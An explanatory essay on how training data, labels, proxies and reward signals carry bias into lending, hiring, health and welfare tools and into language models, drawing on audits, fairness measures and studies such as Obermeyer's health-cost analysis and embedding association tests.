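# How training data and reward signals carry bias into AI systems, and whether machine bias is easier to detect than human bias

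## What does it mean for a trained system to be biased?

AI systems learn from records of what people wrote, decided and preferred, and they can reproduce the prejudices and gaps in those records. Researchers call this algorithmic bias, or machine bias. They have looked for it in tools that score loan applicants and criminal defendants, and more recently in chatbots that give advice.

In a recent example, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), four language models were asked what salary a job candidate should aim for. Each comparison changed only the candidate's first name and pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation the same. Across 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When ranking 25 things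 a candidate might negotiate, the models also put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, though no prompt mentioned a family.

A system is biased, in the sense used here, if it treats or describes social groups in systematically different ways that the purpose of the task does not justify. The difference must be systematic because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different salaries. One pair of answers shows very little, which is why Born and colleagues ran 20,000 queries per model. Some differences are justified. As the textbook chapter *Classification* points out, a doctor may have a sound reason to prescribe differently by race where race tracks an underlying medical cause. Some authors define bias more broadly. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic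 Bias*, includes any "disparate performance or outcomes" based on attributes of a person or group.

A gap between groups counts as bias whichever group it disadvantages. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job candidates who differed only in name and asked whether each should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. Every later model showed either no reliable gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-sounding names.

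A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. A label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict, such as whether a past borrower repaid. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A hospital that wants to predict illness may use health spending as a proxy for it, and make that the label. A lender that deletes race from its files may keep postcodes, which in a segregated city carry much of the same information.

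Philosophers disagree about when a trait counts as a proxy for race or sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes one account that requires the trait to be useful for prediction only because it correlates with the protected attribute, and another that requires past discrimination to explain the correlation. A postcode probably fails the first test, because it also tracks wealth, but passes the second.

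### How the systems learn

A prediction system starts from examples. In lending, each example is one past borrower: a list of inputs, such as income and credit history, and a label, repaid or not. The developer also picks an objective, a number that measures how badly a set of predictions misses the labels. A common one adds up squared errors:

Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for borrower i's inputs, yᵢ is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and r(xᵢ) is the predicted score. Training searches for the scoring rule r that makes the total small. The lender then sets a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

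*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people often confuse. The trainer uses past examples to produce the screener, and the screener scores new applicants. People choose the label, inputs, examples and objective that go into the trainer. With unlimited data, the best possible score under the squared-error objective for people with inputs x is the share of them who repaid. So even a perfect trainer reproduces a summary of the recorded population, including any unfairness that shaped the records.

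A language model trains in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, uses a very large corpus of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise, averaged over the corpus, as

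Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

with one term for each position t. Grammar and facts help a model to guess the next word, and so do stereotypes, wherever the text contains them. The product is a base model, which completes text but does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Next, annotators compare alternative responses to a prompt and mark the better one, which saves them from writing a response themselves. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which response people would prefer. It can then score any new response.

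That score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a number attached to something the system did. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. For a language model, it is the model's probabilities over responses. Exploration means trying actions that the policy does not currently favour to find out what reward they bring. A language model explores by sampling several different responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. A response that the model never produces gets no score, so training has no direct evidence about it.

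The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups it with RLHF under preference fine-tuning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one prompt and scores each relative to the others. The score can also come from a program instead of a model of human preferences. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes training with unit tests for code or exact-match checks on answers, where no annotator's preference enters the score directly.

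### Four measures, and why they conflict

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and approves everyone with a high score. In group A 500 would repay, and in group B 320 would. (A real lender rarely learns what the people it refused would have done. Invented numbers have the advantage here.)

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of applicants approved | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
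| Error rate: share refused, among those who would repay | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Error rate: share approved, among those who would not repay | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| Calibration: share who would repay, among high scorers | 80% | 80% | none |
| Calibration: share who would repay, among low scorers | 20% | 20% | none |
| Signal change: share of all 2,000 files approved under a name from each group | 35% | 35% | none |

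A creditworthy applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one from group A. Yet a high score means the same thing in both groups, and swapping the names on the files changes nothing, so the gap must come from the other inputs.

When groups differ in their base rate, meaning the share of each group that has the outcome in question, selection rates, error rates and calibration cannot in general all be equal across the groups. For a yes-or-no decision, part of the proof in *Classification* needs only one formula. Among approved applicants, the share who repay is

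TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the share of good payers the lender approves, and FPR is the share of bad payers it approves. Say the lender forces the error rates to match, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. Only p now differs, and the result has to differ with it: 80% of approved applicants repay in group A and about 65% in group B. Approval rates stay apart as well, at 50% and 39%. A tool that never made a mistake would escape the clash between error rates and calibration, but it would still approve the two groups at different rates.

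The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both statements were true, and each side treated its own measure as the test of fairness.

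These three measures describe a pattern of outcomes but not its cause, so a spiteful loan officer and an unequal society could produce the same figures. An experiment that changes only the group signal gets closer to a cause. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt in which a user mentions being male or female, or belonging to some ethnic or migrant group, and asks what base salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The model must reply with only a dollar figure. Across four models, 111 of 400 pairs of personas received significantly different advice. But when the researchers had the models adopt the personas and answer multiple-choice exam questions, only 2 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

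The same model can show different biases in different tasks, so we need to specify the task before we can say whether a model is biased. Three of the models that Born and colleagues tested also appear in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. In Born and colleagues' tests, all three advised women to ask for less money than men. When screening job candidates in the hiring audit, Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable gender gap.

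*Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the same textbook as *Classification*, treats most such experiments as tests of blindness, meaning tests of whether a decision-maker uses the attribute directly. They miss the attribute's indirect effects through neighbourhood or schooling, which the experimenter holds fixed. The choice of cue matters too, since a name may suggest social class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, across 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways.

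Sometimes the experiment finds no significant difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. A gap that appears under one wording is good evidence of how the model responds to that wording, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves in general.

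### When an accurate system is still called biased

US discrimination law, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain, distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, through an open rule or a hidden motive. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without an adequate justification, such as a strong connection to the requirements of the job. A complaint against the invented lender would most naturally be one of disparate impact, since the names made no difference.

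A harder case is a system that describes an unequal society accurately but is called biased for acting on that description. Born and colleagues consider the defence that the models' salary advice merely reflects what they have learned about real averages, since women may care more about flexible hours and men more about pay. They reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination whether or not the average is right, and that workplace norms and expected caregiving helped to form those preferences. Disparate treatment law supports the first point, because an employer may not treat women worse on the basis of a statistic about how often women leave, even a convincing one.

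Whether a system is biased is more contentious when it never uses the protected attribute. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans, so a lender that looks only at finances will tend to score them lower. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, and the lender could satisfy it. Benjamin Eva goes further and thinks it unfair to score two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Deborah Hellman argues that if past injustice produced the difference, the lender has a moral reason not to carry that injustice into a new domain, though other reasons can outweigh it. All three could accept the same data, but they disagree about what the purpose of lending justifies, and more accurate prediction will not settle that.

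### Detecting, tracing and correcting

Detecting a bias means showing that it exists, tracing it means finding its cause, and correcting it means removing it. Success at one of these steps does not imply success at the next.

The salary audit detected a difference but could not trace its source. Born and colleagues say it could come from the pretraining data, RLHF, the hidden instructions a provider adds to each conversation, or the way the model samples its words. Separating these would take other methods, such as changing the training data under controlled conditions, comparing versions of the model saved during training, or examining its internal workings. Tracing bias seems easier in a prediction tool, at least if the developer keeps records. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an investigator with access to the data, the inputs and the objective can work out how much each contributed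 to a gap, and how much of the gap reflects differences that existed before anyone built the tool.

A bias can also go away without a public explanation. In the hiring audit, OpenAI's models favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black-sounding names by 0.61 points in 2024, then showed no reliable gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training were responsible, but their evidence is limited to yes-or-no answers from finished models, which cannot identify the specific change.

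## How does skewed data turn into skewed decisions?

It is easier to see how bias gets into a prediction tool than into a chatbot, because somebody chose the tool's examples, inputs and label. The data can go wrong in four ways. Some groups may be missing from the examples, or appear too rarely for the tool to learn much about them. The labels may record prejudiced decisions. The labels may also measure the wrong thing, such as health spending when the user cares about illness. Finally, the records may show outcomes only for people who were selected earlier, such as applicants who got a loan.

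Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in true outcomes + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded label and the outcome that matters. Estimation error is the difference between the tool's average prediction for a group and that group's actual average label. Better labels and more data can shrink both errors, but changing the tool will not remove the gap in true outcomes, which comes from the society the tool describes. The equation leaves out people whose outcomes nobody recorded, so selection has to be treated separately.

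### Groups that are missing or thin in the sample

Small samples give noisy estimates. If 80% of a group repay their loans, an estimate based on 10,000 borrowers will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points, and one based on 100 borrowers by about 4. Scores for the smaller group will therefore be less reliable, and they may be too generous or too harsh.

A thin sample can also push scores in one direction. Suppose that in group A, people who change jobs often repay 60% of the time. In group B, where many people do seasonal work, frequent job changers repay 90% of the time. If group B makes up 5% of the job changers in the data and the tool cannot tell the groups apart, the score that minimises squared error for all of them is

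0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 90% = 61.5%

That is nearly right for group A and far too low for group B. Ten times as much data with the same mix would produce the same result. To correct this, the lender would have to let the tool distinguish the groups, or find an input that explains why job changes mean different things for the two groups.

Kusner and Loftus (2020) give face detection as an example in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. They write that if the software struggles to find Black people's faces, its developers probably trained it mostly on images of white people. This is an inference from the failure, but a developer could check it by counting the images.

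### Labels that repeat past decisions

A label can also be someone's earlier decision. A company that wants to automate hiring may have years of records showing which applicants its recruiters interviewed, but much less information about how well those applicants would have done the job. A tool trained on those records predicts which applicants a recruiter would interview.

Amazon's recruiting tool is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral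 way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that the models would not find other ways to sort candidates. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

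A shortage of women's résumés would not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose a company receives 900 applications from men and 100 from women, and its recruiters interview 30% of each. The word "women's" then does not help a model predict who gets an interview. If the recruiters interview only 20% of the women, the word does help, and training will give it a negative weight. A model that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past employees would penalise the word too, even if the recruiters had been fair.

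Dastin does not report exactly what Amazon's models predicted. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, working from news reports, took them to predict what recruiters would do with a résumé. In his 2019 talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, he compared this to automating a baseball umpire by copying umpires' past calls, including their mistakes, even though the rules define the strike zone. Amazon dropped the tool, but that did not change the hiring process that had produced its data.

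### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Labels can be accurate and still cause bias, if they measure a proxy that relates differently to the real goal in each group. Suppose a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, and selects everyone whose predicted cost exceeds some threshold T. At the same level of illness, group A's care costs $10,000 and group B's costs $8,000. If cost is proportional to illness, and we call that level of illness 1, then

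- a member of group A passes the threshold when illness reaches T / 10,000
- a member of group B passes it when illness reaches T / 8,000

The ratio is 10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25, so members of group B must be 25% sicker to get the same help. This would happen even if the tool predicted every patient's cost perfectly.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial tool that US health systems used. The tool helped choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

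Outside researchers can rarely see the label a commercial tool is trained to predict, but this team had the tool's inputs, objective and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

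The tool's spending forecasts were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

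The two findings are consistent because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work. Discrimination by doctors and mistrust of the health system may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed to the spending gap.

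The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many people the tool was passing over. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new tools in the same way on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Race was still not an input. Each tool produced a group of patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk:

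| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, which was still far below the 46.5% from the simulated swap. The new tool was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) incorrectly presents 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

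Doctors' discretion did little to fix the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of risk scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

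Cost was a convenient target, it correlates strongly with illness, and the rest of the industry used it too. Rambachan and colleagues offer a less innocent explanation, that cost may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers that want to maximise profit, but the wrong one for society. Mullainathan, a co-author of both papers, thought the manufacturer's cooperation suggested a misunderstanding. The distinction matters because a company that made a mistake may be more willing to adopt a better label than one that is paid to hold down costs. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its objective could certify an unequal policy.

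### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

The health tool did not use race, but its predictions were still biased. The simplest reason is that leaving out race does not fix a bad label. Even when the label is biased only because past decision-makers reacted directly to race, other inputs can reintroduce the bias. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that postcodes can do this, as can a person's vocabulary, which may reveal gender or upbringing.

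Suppose a lender's past staff approved 70% of group A and 40% of equally qualified applicants from group B, and a new tool learns to predict approval. The lender deletes group membership but keeps the neighbourhood. The best prediction for someone in neighbourhood x is then

P(A | x) × 70% + P(B | x) × 40%

where P(A | x) is the share of applicants there who belong to group A. A neighbourhood that is 90% group B gets a score of 43%, and one that is 90% group A gets 67%. If the groups are equal in size and everyone lives in one of these two kinds of neighbourhood, the average scores are 64.6% for group A and 45.4% for group B. One imperfect proxy has preserved about 19 of the original 30 points. Adding a first name, a school and a list of purchases would identify the group more accurately and bring the gap closer to 30.

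The developer could keep deleting inputs, but many of them contain information about both repayment and race. Kusner and Loftus describe this as a hard choice between throwing away all the data and keeping biased data.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that records the settlement, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used a school's Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with that school, until September 2017. An applicant could get a worse score because of how other people from the same school had repaid their loans. The Attorney General alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. People had chosen the variables and weights in that early model by hand,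 so the alleged disparity did not come from machine learning.

The same document alleges that Earnest later designed another model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier loan decisions. Until 2018 the company's underwriters could override the models' recommendations, with no written policy for when to do so, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, but agreed to test its lending models every year and keep records of their training data, inputs and predictions.

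Deleting an attribute such as race from a tool's inputs can make a bias worse. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for equally able Black students, a Black student with a lukewarm letter will tend to get better college grades than a white student with the same letter. A tool given race as an input can learn this and adjust. Without race, it gives both students the same score, which is too low for the Black student. The correction works only if college grades are a fairer measure than the letters, and using race this way may be illegal.

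### Outcomes known only for people someone selected

Like lenders, police and courts learn outcomes only for the people they select. Police learn whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search that person, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge grants release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the people who made those selections were prejudiced, it seems natural to expect a tool trained on the results to reproduce their prejudice, an idea summarized as "bias in, bias out".

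Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the opposite can happen. In their main example, police officers decide which stopped pedestrians to search. The officers see things that aren't recorded, such as a pedestrian's behavior, and are willing to search Black pedestrians on weaker evidence.

In a hypothetical group of pedestrians with identical records, the chance of carrying contraband varies with behaviour and is spread evenly between 0% and 40% for Black and white pedestrians alike. Officers search white pedestrians whose chance is at least 20%, but Black pedestrians whose chance is at least 10%. Among those searched, the average chance is 30% for white pedestrians and 25% for Black pedestrians. A tool trained on those searches will rate Black pedestrians as less risky, although the two groups are equally risky.

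The general argument is short. Among Black pedestrians with the same record, the average chance for those whom officers search is

μ + E[u | u ≥ c − τ − μ]

Here μ is the average chance for everyone with that record, and u is how far a person's behaviour moves their chance above or below μ. The search threshold is c for white pedestrians, and officers set it lower by τ for Black pedestrians. A larger τ brings lower-risk people into the searches, so the average chance among those searched falls. In the example, μ and c are 20% and τ is 10 points, so the average among the Black pedestrians searched is 25%. If officers searched every Black pedestrian, that average would fall to 20%, the true value.

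The result also holds when prejudice produces fewer labels instead of more. A manager who demands more of Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will be stronger on average in ways their résumés do not show. A tool trained on employees' performance will then predict higher performance for Black applicants. Rambachan and colleagues make the same argument about bail. If judges release Black defendants only when they are especially low-risk, released Black defendants will appear safer in the records than released white ones.

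The choice of label can turn the result around. With the same officers and pedestrians, three ways of building the tool give these predictions:

| What the tool predicts | Whose records it uses | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People whom officers searched | 30% | 25% |
| Whether an officer searches | Everyone stopped | 50% | 75% |
| Whether an officer searches and finds contraband | Everyone stopped, counting those not searched as having none | 15% | 18.75% |

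Rambachan and Roth call the first pattern bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance. In the first row, prejudice affects only who ends up in the data, while in the other two it changes the label itself. If Mullainathan was right about what Amazon's tool predicted, the tool belongs with the second row, and so does a lending model built to copy underwriters.

Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which contain more than 350,000 searches. They treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as the information hidden from the tool. To create data sets with different amounts of bias, they discarded some of the searches using different risk thresholds for Black and white pedestrians. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a tool predicting contraband put fewer of them in the riskier half, while tools trained on the other two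 labels put more of them there. The effect therefore persists in realistic data with a standard statistical model. But the researchers set the thresholds themselves, so the result doesn't show that real officers choose whom to search this way.

The theorem requires three conditions: selective labels, a decision-maker who applies a different threshold to one group, and useful information that the decision-maker has but the tool lacks. It still holds under some kinds of random error in officers' judgments, but the result may differ if officers hold false stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. Removing race from the inputs changes nothing if the other inputs reveal it completely. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can widen or narrow.

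The theorem also assumes that the label is accurate. A record of whether a search found contraband is fairly hard to dispute, unless an officer planted the contraband or ignored it on someone else. But an arrest depends on an officer's decision, and more policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests there for the same amount of crime. A tool that predicts arrests can therefore inherit bias from the police, and more so if they use its predictions to decide where to patrol.

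Bias reversal does not make a tool fair either. In the example, both predictions were too high, and in the hiring case, more prejudice makes the predictions for Black applicants less accurate. Reversal can also hurt a group that decision-makers tried to help. If a college admits members of one group using a lower threshold, those students may do worse on average than their files suggest, and a tool trained on their grades will predict lower grades for later applicants from that group.

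Amsterdam's model for predicting which welfare applications deserved investigation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has inherited a bias or reversed it. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model learned from past investigations, and none of its 15 inputs explicitly described a protected attribute. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the first version flagged 44% of those without Dutch citizenship and 26% of those with it.

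The city's caseworkers, by contrast, appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Bias reversal could explain the difference, because if caseworkers needed stronger grounds to investigate a non-Dutch applicant, those investigations would turn up problems more often. But the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and caseworkers may have been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. The two explanations would call for different fixes. The city reweighted the training data by nationality and tried the model on live applications in 2023, where it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city shelved the project that November.

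## How do language models take up stereotypes from text?

Choosing a different label can make a prediction tool less biased. Developers don't have that choice when they pretrain a language model, because the label is the next word of the text.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and 900 of them continue with "she" and 100 with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average score on these sentences is

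0.9 × log₂ q + 0.1 × log₂ (1 − q)

The score is highest, at −0.47, when q is exactly 0.9. An even split between "she" and "he" would score −1. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving "she" a probability of 90%, even if the real share of women among nurses is different, and even if a later user has no reason to want the model to guess the nurse's sex.

The model also generalises, because words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. An association it learns from one set of sentences therefore affects its predictions about sentences that the corpus never contained.

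### Counting associations

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

P(u) is the share of passages that contain the word u, P(v) is the share that contain v, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both. If the words occur independently, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each extra point means the words occur together twice as often, relative to chance.

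Take an invented corpus of a million passages. "Italy" appears in 2,000 of them, "lazy" in 5,000 and "diligent" in 4,000.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Passages found | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and lazy | 10 | 40 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| Italy and diligent | 8 | 4 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 |

The two values differ by 3, so a passage containing "lazy" is 2³ = 8 times as likely to mention Italy as a passage containing "diligent". A model will predict this corpus better if a mention of Italy raises the probability of "lazy" and lowers that of "diligent".

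PMI does not depend on what the passages mean. An article that attacks the stereotype of lazy Italians adds as much to the count as a joke that repeats it. A language model uses word order and context, so it can in principle tell the article from the joke, but both put the same words close together.

### From word counts to word vectors

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers showed that machines pick up stereotypes from text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, calculated from the words that appear near it. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan examined GloVe, a standard set of vectors with 300 numbers for each word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

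The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. People who pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones are thought to associate flowers with pleasantness. For vectors, the researchers replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words, which is larger when the words appear in similar contexts. The association of a word w with pleasant words A rather than unpleasant words B is then

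s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size for flowers versus insects is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large, and the maximum here is 2.

The word vectors reproduced every stereotype tested. They associated flowers with pleasant words more than insects (effect size 1.50), and European American names with pleasant words more than African American names (1.41). Male names were closer to career words, and female names to family words (1.81). These effect sizes are not directly comparable with the results for people, because the "subjects" here are words.

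The same vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that a prejudice differs from any other regularity only in its harmful consequences. If so, no purely statistical procedure can remove the prejudices and keep the rest, because someone has to decide which associations are harmful.

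### Text can distort the world it describes

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) shows that online media can misrepresent society, although a correlation of 0.90 might suggest that text mostly mirrors it. The study examined age, which can be checked against records. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, yet women consistently appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In the sales, production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

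Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones on average, probably because of whom the film industry hires. But the researchers found a similar pattern in text. They took 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", and measured how strongly nine language models associated each one with men and with old age. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the two associations had a correlation of 0.87, whereas census data showed no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the median age of its workers. Even so, the model's associations helped to predict workers' real ages.

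The researchers also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini in June 2024, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. It then scored the résumés out of 100 and rated older applicants higher, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. That difference adds up to little more than one point over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. The résumés resemble the distorted media, but the experiment could not show that the training text was the cause.

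People also pick up stereotypes from online images. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google Images for pictures of occupations and then guessed the average age of people in those occupations. Those who had chosen a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man for the same occupation.

### When a model acquires its stereotypes

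To find out when a model picks up a stereotype, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Companies rarely publish them, but some makers of open models do. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families of open models.

They used two benchmarks made of sentence pairs. Their version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 pairs, in which the description often changes instead of the group, as in "The chess player was Asian" and "The chess player was Hispanic". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50%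 means that the model favors each kind of sentence equally often. Researchers disagree about whether such pairs are a valid measure of bias.

The score rose very early in pretraining. For OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), it rose most steeply in the first 130,000 of 1.9 million steps, or 6.82%.

| Point in the training of OLMo 2 1B | CrowS-Pairs bias score |
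|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training, a shorter stage on different data | 59.8% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the rise during pretraining happened in the first 0.5%. The other models followed the same general pattern.

The increase in a model's preference for stereotyped sentences during training is more informative than the final level. On sentence pairs about religion, the untrained model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability only 21% of the time. It had learned nothing yet, so this must come from incidental features of the sentences. By the end of pretraining the figure had roughly doubled to 43%, though on its own 43% would look like a preference against stereotypes because it is below half.

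Yahia and colleagues think models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are common patterns of co-occurrence, and models become fluent by learning such patterns. Across the pretraining checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with a measure of how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two measures that rise during training will be correlated.

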